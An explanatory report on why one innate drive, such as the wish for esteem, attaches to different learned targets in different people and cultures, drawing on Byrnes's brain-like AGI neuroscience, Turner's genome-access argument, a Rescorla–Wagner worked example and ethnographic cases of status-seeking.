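# Why the same innate drive attaches to different things in different people and cultures

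## What does it mean for one drive to have different targets?

People everywhere get hungry, flinch from pain, find some things foul and like being well thought of. A common explanation is that these tendencies are innate drives, present before people learn anything about particular objects. What people go on to want varies much more. Suppose two men both want to be admired. One grew up in a town that cares about football and spends his evenings practising free kicks. The other grew up among devout neighbours and fasts, prays and studies scripture, mostly out of faith, but also because the people whose opinion matters to him respect piety. Genes don't specify football or any particular scripture. In each man, an innate wish for esteem has become attached to a different learned thing.

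Psychologists, anthropologists and neuroscientists study how one drive comes to have different targets. The question also interests AI safety researchers, because a programmer who gave a machine a human-like drive would need to know what the drive would attach to.

An innate drive is a genetically specified tendency to find certain situations rewarding or aversive, before any learning about particular objects. A trigger is a cue or inner state, such as a bitter taste, a scream or an empty stomach, that sets off an innate reaction without prior learning. A target is a learned concept that a person comes to want or avoid because of an innate drive, such as football for the first man or pork for someone who has come to find it disgusting.

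The philosopher Paul Griffiths complains that people use "innate" for three different properties: developing the same way in many environments, belonging to every member of a species, and being an evolutionary adaptation. A trait can have one of these without the others. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, avoids this ambiguity by using "innate" to mean "unlearned", and this report uses it the same way. Carruthers also warns against equating innate with unalterable. People dislike bitter tastes and chili from the start, yet many adults learn to love them.

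### Where the drives sit and where the concepts sit

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, divides the brain in a way that roughly matches the distinction between drive and target. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless at the start of life and become useful only through experience. The parts that do are the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It holds the world model, the web of concepts that a person builds from experience. The Steering Subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate reactions. Some of these act directly on the body, like goosebumps in the cold, and others are reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.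 Byrnes compares this to machine learning, where the same algorithm can master chess or Go depending on the reward and data that programmers give it.

An innate reflex in mice shows why the two subsystems need separate senses. A mouse runs when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its field of view, because such a blob is often a diving bird. Byrnes argues that this reflex could not run through the visual cortex. The cortex finds its own patterns in what the animal sees, and the genome doesn't determine in advance which neurons, if any, will store "expanding dark blob". So the brainstem does its own crude visual processing, and the escape circuit connects to that.

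By the same reasoning, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to most of what people think about. It can respond to sugar on the tongue, but not to grades, debt, popularity or soy sauce unless some further mechanism gives it access to them. Yet people want good grades and dread debt. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes holds that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives.

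Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. According to Byrnes, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly supports the idea. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think evolution equipped the mind with many specialised modules, and Byrnes expects they would probably disagree strongly. Carruthers is closer to their view and argues for a good number of innate learning mechanisms, each suited to one domain. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because a specialised mechanism for learning about food or social groups still has to learn which foods and which groups.

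### Can genes point a drive at a concept?

The sharpest statement of the problem comes from Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, starts from an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably contain some concept of a tree. But before training, the engineer has no idea which circuits will hold that concept or in what code, and so cannot write a program that looks it up. Turner thinks that genes are in the same position with respect to a human brain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

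1. People learn concepts such as death, family and social status during their lives.
2. Learning does not put a given concept at a predictable place in the brain, or in a predictable code.
3. To attach a drive directly to the concept of death, genes would have to build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays quiet otherwise.
4. Such a circuit needs something fixed to connect to, and by step 2 there is nothing fixed.
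5. So genes cannot make people afraid of death by wiring fear to the concept.

Turner's argument doesn't apply to the senses. Development places cells in the retina reliably, so genes could build a circuit that detects a cute face and releases reward. But Turner rules out direct wiring to anything abstract, including detectors for thinking about one's family, cheating on a partner or noticing that somebody has higher status. If the argument is right, evolution must have produced the values that involve these concepts through simpler mechanisms and learning.

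Step 2 is an empirical claim, and how well it holds up depends on the scale. Turner considers the possibility that concepts form at predictable positions relative to one another, but rejects it because people born blind develop very different functional areas and still care about other people. Brain imaging weakens that argument somewhat. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024) reports brain scans of 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people as they judged how similar pairs of words were in meaning. In both groups, animal words activated an upper part of the precuneus, a region on the inner face of the parietal lobe, more than place words did. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (Plaza, Renier and colleagues, 2023), early-blind people learned to recognise schematic faces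 that a device had turned into sound, and these activated a region that normally responds to the sight of faces. So at a coarse scale, blind and sighted people share some of the layout.

This regularity fades at a finer scale. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*, which draws on more than 9,900 people, finds that brain networks have similar general locations but vary greatly in layout from person to person. In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026), four of ten people had a language region inside a stretch of prefrontal cortex where the other six had none. An innate connection for the fear of death would have to link to "death" but not to "sleep", "illness" or "funeral". A patch that prefers animals to places is far less specific than that. So although Turner's evidence from blindness is weak,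 the conclusion probably holds for specific concepts.

A better reply is that genes might specify how to search for a concept in the brain, rather than its location. One critic offered a deliberately silly version, in which the genome carries a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has matured, a connection grows to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. The genome could similarly identify the concept of death through hints: it follows grave illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures powerless. These hints would only have to select the right concept, not define it, so they could work both in a culture that believes in ghosts and in one that doesn't.

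Neuroscientists already do something like this from the outside. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (Tang and Huth, 2026) matches parts of one person's cortex to parts of another's by comparing their responses to the same stories or silent films. The method works, which shows that meanings can be found by example. But it requires a scanner, shared stimuli and a statistical fit over thousands of points in each brain, and genes would have to build some biological substitute for all of that. Another participant in the debate gave a simpler explanation for the fear of death, which is that death is bad for almost anything else a person might want, so the fear needs no wiring of its own. Adults often have to tell children that death is bad and not just a long sleep, which would be odd if the dread arrived together with the concept.

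Other replies to Turner's essay appeal to real animals. A newly hatched chick follows large moving things that stay close by, nearly always the hen, and learns to recognise her in particular. If a human or a glider is there during the critical window, the chick follows that instead. The commenter who raised this calls it "proxy matching" and counts it as a case of genes reaching a learned concept through a crude stand-in. Turner answers that imprinting uses only direct sensory cues, so it was never inaccessible to genes. Another commenter argues that the circuits that handle hunger and danger are far older than the cortex, and that the cortex learns to predict their signals, which is why thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off bodily fear. Turner agrees that this older circuitry deserves more attention, but questions whether anyone knows that it gives genes access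 to particular mental models.

Turner's reading leaves a general rule with a few possible exceptions. The critic with the tree pictures also expected only a few things to be hard-coded, which Turner took as near-agreement. Turner first put the probability that genes do reach several interesting mental events at under 4 percent, then at 8, then at 3. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30 percent, after researchers developed gradient routing, a training method that seems able to steer what a network learns into a chosen region. Given that revision, the argument is a good reason to doubt direct wiring, but it doesn't prove that direct wiring is impossible.

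Both sides hold that genes supply the cues and experience supplies the concept. They disagree about whether evolution built special machinery to connect the two or ordinary learning does so. Byrnes's "thought assessors", learned predictors that link thoughts to innate reactions, are one proposal for how ordinary learning could do this. On both accounts, if something else appears alongside the cues, the drive can attach to that instead, as when the chick follows the glider.

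### What can differ between two people

Two people who want different things may still have the same drive. The difference could have any of four sources, and each needs a different explanation.

The strength of the drive can differ. Some people care a great deal about what others think of them and some hardly notice. In the comments under *Social drives 2*, an essay on an innate reward for other people's approval, Byrnes prefers to explain personality differences within one culture by the strength of such drives rather than by childhood, mostly because of research on heritability. Strength affects how much time a person spends on football or prayer, but doesn't by itself determine which of them the person takes up.

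The triggers can differ too. A sighted child can tell from a smile across the room that a parent is pleased, while a child born blind has to tell from a voice or a touch. The drive may be identical in both children, but different cues trigger it, so different experiences can become attached to it.

The footballer and the pious man differ in their targets. A target is also distinct from the means of pursuing it. The footballer hates running up hills in the rain, but he does it because he wants to last ninety minutes on Saturday. Byrnes similarly distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which grow out of those drives and a person's learned knowledge together. The practical test for telling a means from a target is whether the person has a further end in mind. Hill running is a means because the footballer does it with the match in mind, while the match is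 a target because he needn't be thinking about admiration when he plays.

One could instead say that both men have a single target, social status, and that football and prayer are just two means to it. Byrnes has argued against this description. A boy can long to sit at the popular table at lunch and dream of film stardom at dinner without having any concept that connects the two wishes. An innate system connects them by marking both imagined futures as desirable. But many people steer towards prestige very reliably, even when what counts as prestigious changes completely, and this looks like planning around a single concept.

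People probably vary in whether they want esteem itself or a particular activity that brings it. Suppose a footballer moves to a devout town where people admire fasting. If he notices this and takes up fasting within a month, his target was esteem itself, whereas looking for a place to play would mean it was football.

### Three senses of "predictable"

A drive's target can be predictable in three senses, depending on what the forecaster knows beforehand. The forecaster might know only the drive, the drive and the person's surroundings, or the whole history of what happened to the person and in what order.

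- **The same target everywhere.** Knowing the drive is enough. A child who touches a flame comes to avoid flames, in any country and any century.
- **A target that follows lawfully from the surroundings.** The drive alone is not enough, but the drive plus the surroundings is. Byrnes describes a Carol who deeply admires a Doris. Whatever Doris happens to like, be it honesty, loyalty or baggy jeans, Carol has a reason to take up, because doing so links her with it in Doris's mind. Nobody could get from the human genome to baggy jeans. Somebody who knew Doris's tastes could make a decent guess about Carol's.
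- **A target that depends on accidents of history.** Two chicks with the same innate circuits hatch in the same barn, where a hen and a farmer both come and go. One chick has the hen beside it at the critical time and the other has the farmer, and they end up following different things. This is path dependence: the drive and the surroundings are the same, and the order of events makes the difference. A forecaster would need the full record, which in human lives almost nobody has.

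The lawful sense applies beyond Carol's case. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval work as reward and punishment, which helps pass norms on. If so, knowing what a community praises should help predict what its children will want, though how much it helps is an empirical question.

The answer also depends on how finely one describes the target. Nearly all chicks follow whatever large moving thing stayed near them early on, but it is an accident that a particular chick follows the farmer. Likewise, it could be true almost everywhere that people want to do what their neighbours admire, even if we can't predict that a particular man will want to play on the left wing. Some of the disagreement about how predictable human values are may come from people describing those values at different levels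 of detail.

### If disgust is not an innate unit

The account so far assumes that the familiar emotions are innate, which some psychologists doubt. Lindquist (2026), in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, treats "anger", "fear" and "disgust" as categories that people learn from their culture. On this view, brains share the more basic features of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels) and arousal. In many Western groups anger goes with blocked goals and a readiness to assert oneself, while in Japan, Lindquist reports, it goes with a breach of harmony and a wish to mend the relationship. The meaning of "disgust" also varies between languages. According to a study that *Grima* describes, English speakers use the word for bad tastes, sources of infection, blood and injury, improper sex and moral violations. Korean speakers use their equivalent for only the first three,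 and the Malayalam translation covers none of the five.

Others hold that bodily emotions did evolve and that the variation lies mainly in how people represent them. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2025), van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret want to reconcile the two theories by using "emotion" for the body's evolved response to an event and "feeling" for the mental representation of that response. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025), Barrett, Atzil and colleagues, including Lindquist, reject this proposal and call the theories irreconcilable.

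If the doubters are right, the question is less neat, but we would still have to explain why one person comes to avoid pork while another enjoys it. The definition of a drive requires only that people find certain situations rewarding or aversive before they learn about particular objects. Lindquist keeps valence, and allows that some emotion concepts may be related to basic primate motivations such as the need for company. But we could no longer assume that revulsion at rotten meat and revulsion at a broken purity rule come from one drive just because English has one word for both. Byrnes makes a similar concession from the other side, since he doesn't expect innate circuits to match the English names of emotions one to one. The claim that one drive has many targets is fairly safe for hunger, but for disgust it is a hypothesis, and testing it would mean looking for an innate reaction shared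 by the different cases we call disgust.

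## How does a drive come to rest on a particular learned object?

Whatever the right list of innate drives is, each drive needs a route from an innate reaction to a learned concept. Steven Byrnes has worked out one in detail. First, a trigger sets off an innate reaction. Then a thought assessor, an initially untrained predictor, learns which thoughts usually come just before that reaction. Once trained, it can set off the reaction without the trigger, so the reaction spreads to related thoughts. Whether a drive attaches to football or prayer depends mostly on what the person was thinking about when the reaction occurred.

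### From a trigger to a thought

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) uses fear of spiders as its running example. A circuit in the brainstem reacts to small skittering shapes. The circuit is crude, so centipedes and harmless spiders set it off, while a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still may not. When it fires, the person's body becomes aroused, their eyes turn towards whatever moved, and their attention involuntarily follows. Byrnes thinks this shift of attention matters a good deal for what they learn. Without it, a man who is daydreaming about a pop singer when a spider appears could end up nervous about the singer. Because the spider pushes the daydream out of his mind, his brain connects the nervousness with spiders instead.

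A thought assessor connects the drive to the learned object. It receives signals from the cortex, where the concepts are, and uses them to predict one particular bodily reaction. The Steering Subsystem then sends back a signal of the actual reaction. If the two differ, the assessor's connections change strength so that its next prediction is closer. Byrnes proposes that the brain has dozens to hundreds of these assessors side by side, including one for goosebumps and another for the stress hormone cortisol. The one that matters most for wanting things predicts valence, the brain's overall estimate of whether the current thought is good or bad.

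This arrangement avoids Turner's objection to direct wiring. Genes determine that a particular small group of neurons triggers goosebumps, and learning determines what activates those neurons. Two people can therefore have the same goosebump neurons in the same place but get goosebumps from different things.

Experiments support parts of this account. Animals learn from the gap between what they expected and what happened, and short bursts of activity in the midbrain's dopamine neurons seem to encode such a gap. Experiments on rodents have also shown that small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can control innate reactions, including social ones. The full bank of predictors, each with its own reaction and teaching signal, is Byrnes's hypothesis. In its support, *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (Byrnes, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Lischinsky and colleagues on two small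 groups of cells in the amygdala that are already distinct in the embryo. The two groups were active in very different situations and connected to different cells downstream. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for hundreds of groups, and Byrnes says he has no "super-solid evidence either way". Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a favourable account of the theory, by a researcher who had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain. Their agreement is some encouragement, but it isn't experimental evidence.

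The last step, the spread to related thoughts, keeps the fear going when the spider is out of sight. Someone who has just watched a large spider disappear behind the sofa is in as much danger as before, but the detector in the brainstem no longer has anything to detect. Suppose the brain punished only the sight of a spider. The thought of one behind the sofa would still be unpleasant for a while, because it resembles the sight. But no punishment would follow that thought, so the brain would gradually learn that hidden spiders are fine and that shutting one's eyes solves the problem. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes that the assessor's output feeds into the innate circuit and sets off the real reaction, including the punishment, so the thought stays unpleasant. Someone who fears spiders will therefore feel jittery when he imagines one, when he is told there is one behind him, and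 perhaps when he looks at cobwebs or a certain corner of the basement.

Wanting works in the same way. A woman who feels cold downstairs thinks of her cosy sweater and goes up to get it. The warmth it gives her is an innate reward. Because she has kept the plan in mind on the way up, her brain can connect the warmth with the plan in a single step, without working back through every stair. The next time she is cold, the thought of the sweater feels good at once, which keeps her climbing for the thirty seconds before she gets any warmth. During those seconds the brainstem has no evidence of its own, so it accepts the prediction. When evidence arrives, it overrides the prediction, and the assessor learns from any difference. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so comes to seem good as an end in itself. In the terms used here, the sweater has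 become a target.

In Byrnes's model, overrides can also detach a reaction from its target. He retells a story by the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights at school but wanted to join the stage crew for *Brigadoon*. The drama teacher had him climb a 12-foot ladder in the middle of the stage and stand at the top until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then the fear suddenly stopped. He went on to love adjusting the lights near the ceiling. Byrnes suggests that the fear assessors kept up the same output because nothing around Burns was changing, until some circuit in the brainstem shut off the alarm and the resulting error retrained them. He concedes that this explanation is speculation on top of speculation.

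Some attachments are harder to undo, such as a young bird's attachment to whatever it imprinted on. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) sketches a possible mechanism in which a crude visual detector trains a "mommy" assessor during the critical window, and then the teaching signal stops for good. If that is right, how long a target lasts depends partly on how long its assessor keeps learning, so the target of a weak drive could be permanent and outlast that of a strong one.

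### How approval could become a reward

The brainstem can detect a spider by its look or a sweater by its feel, but it can't detect admiration directly because admiration has no characteristic look or feel. A thought assessor can't learn to detect admiration on its own, because something else has to supply the teaching signal.

Byrnes's proposed solution is a circuit that detects how another person seems to feel. For example, a boy scores in training, and his coach then turns and looks at him.

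1. The coach's face and gaze set off innate detectors for people. These feed a common signal in the boy's Steering Subsystem, which means roughly "I am thinking about a person".
2. That signal briefly cuts the boy's attention to his own body. For a fraction of a second, any feeling represented in his cortex is one that he associates with the coach, and here it is pleasure.
3. An assessor that learned to recognise pleasure from the boy's own feelings responds to this one too. The "person" signal and the "pleasure" signal are now on together, which amounts to "that person seems pleased".
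4. A further setting marks the coach as friend or enemy. If he is a friend, the boy gets a reward. If he is an enemy, the sign flips and his pleasure is unpleasant.
5. The boy's own arousal at that moment scales the result up or down.

The reward is roughly the product of how high the stakes feel, whether the other person is a friend (+) or an enemy (−), and how pleased that person seems.

The steps described so far would make the boy want his coach to be happy, whether or not he is the reason. He comes to want the coach to be happy with *him* because of timing. The circuit responds most strongly when someone meets your eye, turns to face you or walks up and says hello, and at all of those moments the other person is thinking about you. So the boy's biggest rewards come when somebody feels good about him. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward, and uses Sympathy Reward for the reward that comes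 when the other person is thinking about something else. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) also puts the peak of Approval Reward at moments when two people are paying attention to each other.

Many people are kind but indifferent to praise, or vain and not very kind. Byrnes argues that one circuit can produce both kindness and a desire for praise without the two rising and falling together, because their balance depends on which situations set the circuit off. Somebody who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts reliably to eye contact will get most of her rewards while others are thinking about her, and will end up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Byrnes guesses that thrill-seekers and extraverts, whose arousal is low to begin with, lean this way, but hasn't checked. Psychologists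 could test this guess with existing questionnaires.

Byrnes is very confident in the innate detectors for people and the learned predictors, and fairly confident in the brief reading of other people's feelings, but describes the circuit that turns those feelings into reward as new, speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the neurons for the friend-or-enemy setting. The 2026 preprint of the same paper cites research on visual detection in the superior colliculus (part of the brainstem), learning from a teaching signal in the amygdala, and the brainstem's control over attention and learning rates. These findings support the individual parts, but the way Byrnes fits them together remains a conjecture. One could begin to test it by tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its output, since the "thinking about a person" signal should be among the destinations.

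It is also unclear whether the pleasure of approval is innate. Byrnes points out that small children crave admiration when it brings them nothing, that the wish seems to exist in every culture, and that it seems to be missing in some psychopaths, much as sensitivity to pain varies between people. Many adults would also be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for their careers. A sceptic could explain some of these everyday observations differently. A baby learns that a pleased parent brings food and comfort, so pleased faces might become rewarding through learning, and the reward might then spread to film stars much as fear spreads from spiders to cobwebs. But learned desires in Byrnes's model fade once they stop predicting a reward, and people don't seem to tire of compliments from strangers who give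 them nothing else. The innate account looks somewhat better, but everyday examples aren't enough to settle the question.

### Whose approval, and for what

We want approval from some people much more than from others. Byrnes now thinks that how much we want it is proportional to arousal, meaning how important an encounter feels at the time. Byrnes originally thought it was proportional to how much we admire the person. A kind word from a boss you only mildly like can still mean a lot to you. Many things influence arousal, including innate reactions (Byrnes suspects that tall people set one off) and what you have learned about who can affect your life. Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration and constantly tried to make them laugh, but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

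Whose approval a person seeks affects what they learn to want, because different people approve of different things. Thirteen-year-olds tend to admire seventeen-year-olds and find forty-year-olds embarrassing, so they pick up the older teenagers' tastes and sometimes openly reject the adults'. Two children in one household could therefore have the same drive at the same strength but learn to want different things because they look up to different people.

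Byrnes derives credit-seeking, esteem-seeking and norm-following, which look like separate motives, from this one reward. In each case, another person feels good while thinking about you. The footballer passes to a teammate, who scores and is grateful, and rewards like that teach him to want credit. The barman is glad to see him simply because people like him, and he learns to want esteem. In the devout town, the neighbours are pleased to see the other man keep the fast, and he learns to want to do what people there think proper. When the other person feels bad instead, the reward becomes negative and produces blame-avoidance, with its excuses and sugar-coated reports. Some writers treat status as the innate goal behind all of these, but Byrnes thinks the two theories predict much the same behaviour.

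"Norm-following" is an imprecise name for the last of these motives. The first person to wear a new style isn't following an existing norm, but still hopes that certain people will like it. And most people who rebel against the norms around them are probably following norms they got elsewhere, such as from films or history books.

The theory has more trouble explaining why people enforce norms. A reader objected that Carol can impress Doris by scolding someone who breaks Doris's favourite rule only if Doris already takes scolding as a sign that Carol cares about the rule. If nobody had ever scolded anyone, Doris wouldn't take it that way, and nobody would have a reason to start scolding to win approval. Byrnes conceded the point and suggested that the first scoldings came from ordinary conflict. If one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one, each girl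 gets angry at the other for standing in her way. Everyone sees scenes like this and learns that people get angry at those who do what they dislike. From then on, Carol can show Doris that she cares about the rule by getting angry at someone who breaks it. This is plausible, but it depends on a rule for how friends turn into enemies, which Byrnes hasn't worked out.

### From approval to pride

The thought of a pleased friend can set off Approval Reward, just as the thought of a spider can set off fear. The reward is much weaker than the one from a friend's actual approval, but it takes no effort and arrives at once. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans gets a little of it from putting on a pair and briefly picturing how they would react. Byrnes takes this to be what we call pride, and guesses that some people do it as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. The evidence for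 the habit is introspective. Byrnes reports an urge to reread an essay immediately after someone important has praised it, and attributes the urge to dimly imagining that person reading and liking each paragraph.

Pride can keep a drive attached to its learned object even when nobody is watching. The man in the devout town keeps his fast when he is alone, partly because he can still imagine how breaking it would look. Knowing that nobody will find out doesn't immediately stop the reaction, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside would stay nervous despite knowing that it can't get out. The imagined judge needn't be anyone he could meet. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes people caring how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character.

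Byrnes thinks that the same process determines which of our desires feel like our own. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone, and her friends all praise the outdoors and find reading embarrassing. When she pictures herself from the outside, she looks better walking than reading, so she will tend to think of walking as what she truly wants and of reading as a bad habit she gives in to. Among bookish friends, she would instead see reading as what she truly wants and blame her restlessness for the pages she hadn't read. The two desires could be equally strong in either group, but the culture changes which one she identifies with, spends willpower on and would choose to strengthen if she could.

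This helps explain why it is hard to tell whether someone really wants something or is only acting as if they do. On this account, a man who took up fasting because others admired it may come to sincerely want to fast, and his sincerity is no evidence against approval having played a part.

### Two routes to a proud interest

In the route described so far, you care about someone and so come to care about what they like. Byrnes's *Notes* adds a second route, in which the interest comes first. Either route can lead a man named Bob to become a proud wine connoisseur.

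On the person-first route, Bob admires people who think wine is wonderful, though he need not care much for the taste himself at first. When he talks about wine, his friends are delighted and he gets Approval Reward. Later he gets it by imagining their reaction, or that of a celebrity he will never meet. In time, being good at wine becomes part of how he thinks of himself.

On the desire-first route, Bob loves drinking wine for reasons that have nothing to do with other people. Byrnes suggests two ways this pleasure could turn into pride, but calls the details hazy.

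The first works through admiration. Bob meets a stranger who can talk about Burgundy for an hour. Wine excites Bob, so the stranger does too, and Bob's excitement blends into admiration. In Byrnes's circuit, arousal determines how much someone's approval matters, so Bob now cares a lot about the stranger's opinion. The stranger is bound to think well of Bob for knowing about wine, which Bob already enjoyed.

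The second is a kind of leakage between Bob's feelings and the feelings he attributes to others. A boy Byrnes knows begs to have an adult watch him beat the final boss in a video game. He beams with joy when the adult watches, even though the adult tells him bluntly, before and after, that he doesn't care. The boy finds the game thrilling, and this seems to be enough to make the adult seem thrilled to him. Byrnes at first blamed a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. But experience ought to correct such a belief, and the *Notes* now leans towards some sort of cross-talk between thoughts, which could persist even in a person who knows that the listener is bored.

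The two routes are ends of a spectrum, and most enthusiasms probably have some of each, but they lead to different predictions. If Bob came to wine through people, a forecaster should ask whom he admires and what they drink. If he came to it through taste, knowing his earlier friends would be little help, because he chose some of his current ones for their wine collections. Wine lovers would tend to have wine-loving friends in either case, so a survey showing this wouldn't distinguish the routes. It would help to know whether the friendships or the taste came first, or to see what Bob does when his friends give up drinking. His interest should weaken if he took the person-first route, while on the desire-first route he is more likely to stop mentioning wine to them and look for other company.

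Byrnes drew the distinction while thinking about which motives to give an AI, and offers a personal example of the second route. Byrnes traces an unusually strong pride in being honest and clear with other people to a dislike of being confused and a delight in working things out. One person's account of their own motives is weak evidence, but the example shows how much a target can differ from the pleasure it grew out of, since neither a dislike of confusion nor a wish for approval is in itself a wish to be honest.

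### Why the order of approvals matters

When people win approval, several things are usually going on at once. A boy who plays for a church team and prays before the match is doing two admirable things together, and an assessor has to divide the credit between them. The standard model of how learners divide credit is much older than Byrnes's theory. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972 to describe Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts food or a shock.

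Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner wanted to explain, among other things, a finding by Leon Kamin called blocking. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. Then the light and a tone come on together before each meal. When the experimenter plays the tone alone, the animal hardly responds, even though food followed the tone every time. Because the light already predicted the food, the food didn't surprise the animal, and it learned little about the tone.

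The Rescorla–Wagner rule puts this into one line. Each time the reward comes, every cue that is present changes its strength by

change = learning rate × (maximum − total strength of all the cues present)

The term in brackets is the surprise, which is what the learner got minus what the cues together led it to expect. We can apply the rule to approval, with a learning rate of 0.2, a maximum of 1, and both cues starting at zero.

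Child one gets ten approvals for sport alone. The first raises sport from 0 to 0.2, and the second adds 0.2 × 0.8, which makes 0.36. After ten, sport is at 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Then the family becomes more devout, and the next ten approvals come for sport and piety together. Sport already predicts most of the approval, so the surprise is only about 0.11, and each cue gains about 0.02 from the first joint approval and about 0.05 in total from all ten. Child two has the same history, but with piety first.

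| | Child one: sport | Child one: piety | Child two: sport | Child two: piety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ten approvals for the first activity alone | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| After ten more for both together | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| After ten more for the neglected activity alone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

After twenty approvals the children's preferences are mirror images, although the children have the same drive and learning rule and had the same experience in the last ten rounds. More joint approvals would never bring their preferences together, because the two cues gain equal amounts when both are present, so the gap of 0.89 that opened in the first ten rounds stays the same.

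The order of experiences affects the outcome even when the experiences are identical, which is path dependence in the strict sense. The first two children don't show this, because child one had more approval for sport and child two had more for piety. But suppose a third child receives the same twenty approvals as child one, with the ten joint ones first. Sport and piety now share the credit and reach about 0.50 each, and then ten approvals for sport alone raise sport to 0.95. Piety stays at 0.50, about nine times as strong as in child one.

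The last row of the table shows how the gap closes. When child one gets approval for piety with no sport involved, sport can't account for the approval, so the surprise is nearly full, at 0.95. One such occasion raises piety from 0.05 to 0.24. Five raise it to 0.69 and ten to 0.90, and on the thirteenth it catches up with sport. Under this rule, the effect of early experience lasts only until the neglected activity has repeatedly earned approval by itself.

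These numbers illustrate the rule and are not data about children. In real life, some associations are much easier to learn than others (prepared learning), and a child might not notice the piety at all. The strengths also aren't quite amounts of love. At the end of the table, child one's two strengths add up to 1.84, far above the maximum. If approvals for both together then resumed, each would fall short of the combined prediction, and the rule would lower the strengths to about 0.53 and 0.48 within ten rounds. That makes sense for a prediction, since two signs of the same reward don't make the reward twice as large, but it seems odd as a description of a boy who enjoys both football and prayer.

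Psychologists also disagree about whether cues compete during learning or during responding. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, child one never learns a strong association between piety and approval. Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis holds that animals learn both associations, and that the stronger cue masks the weaker one only when the animal responds. If Miller is right and approval works the same way, child one could become interested in piety once sport stopped bringing approval, even without any further approval for piety. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule that can't happen, because a cue's strength changes only when the cue is present. Byrnes's thought assessors also learn from errors, so they should show some blocking, but his theory leaves open which account describes them better.

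The rule also leaves out choice. Kamin's animals got the lights and tones that the experimenter gave them, but a child chooses how to spend the afternoon. Child one already finds the thought of football attractive and the thought of prayer barely so, so he will mostly play football and seldom find out what piety alone would bring him. He might get those thirteen approvals only if he broke a leg or spent a summer with devout grandparents.

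## What has the desire for status come to attach to?

On Pohnpei, an island in Micronesia, men won esteem by competing to bring the largest yam to a feast. The anthropologist William Bascom, who worked there in the 1940s, described how a man grew his best yams in hidden plots, kept his methods secret and might leave a yam in the ground for years. The biggest took several men to carry. The other guests praised whoever had brought the biggest yam for his generosity as well as his skill, and a man who did well often enough could hope for a higher title.

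In two villages in Tamil Nadu, in South India, people earn a good name partly through religious devotion. The anthropologist Eleanor Power recorded who worshipped regularly and who took on painful public rites, such as walking across hot coals. She also asked villagers which neighbours were devout, generous or of good character. People who took part more in worship and these rites had better reputations, and not just for piety. They also had more neighbours they could turn to for support.

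Among the Ache, who traditionally lived by foraging in Paraguay, men gain status by hunting well. *Human Status Criteria*, by Buss, Durkee and colleagues, mentions this case along with hockey in Canada, football in Europe and chest-pounding duels in parts of the Amazon.

Other people get to eat both the yam and the meat. A hunter who kills a large animal has more meat than his family can use. Walking across hot coals feeds no one, but Power argues that such demanding acts of devotion show neighbours what sort of person they are dealing with, and a trustworthy neighbour is useful. *The Roots and Fruits of Social Status in Small-Scale Human Societies* finds that even in the most egalitarian groups of foragers and small-scale farmers, some men have more political influence than others because of their skill at producing food, their generosity, their social support or their physical size.

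These cases show what each community rewards, but they are weaker evidence of what any one person wants. A Pohnpeian man might have cared about the title and found yams dull, in which case yams were a means for him. For another man who loved growing them for their own sake, yams would be a target, as defined earlier.

### Prestige and dominance

Physical size differs from the other three advantages because a large man can get his way by frightening people. Researchers therefore distinguish prestige, rank that others freely grant out of admiration, from dominance, rank taken by threat or force. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, explain prestige as deference given in exchange for knowledge. People defer to a skilled hunter, for example, and in return they get to spend time near him and learn how he hunts. They approach and imitate people with prestige, but fear and avoid people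 who are dominant.

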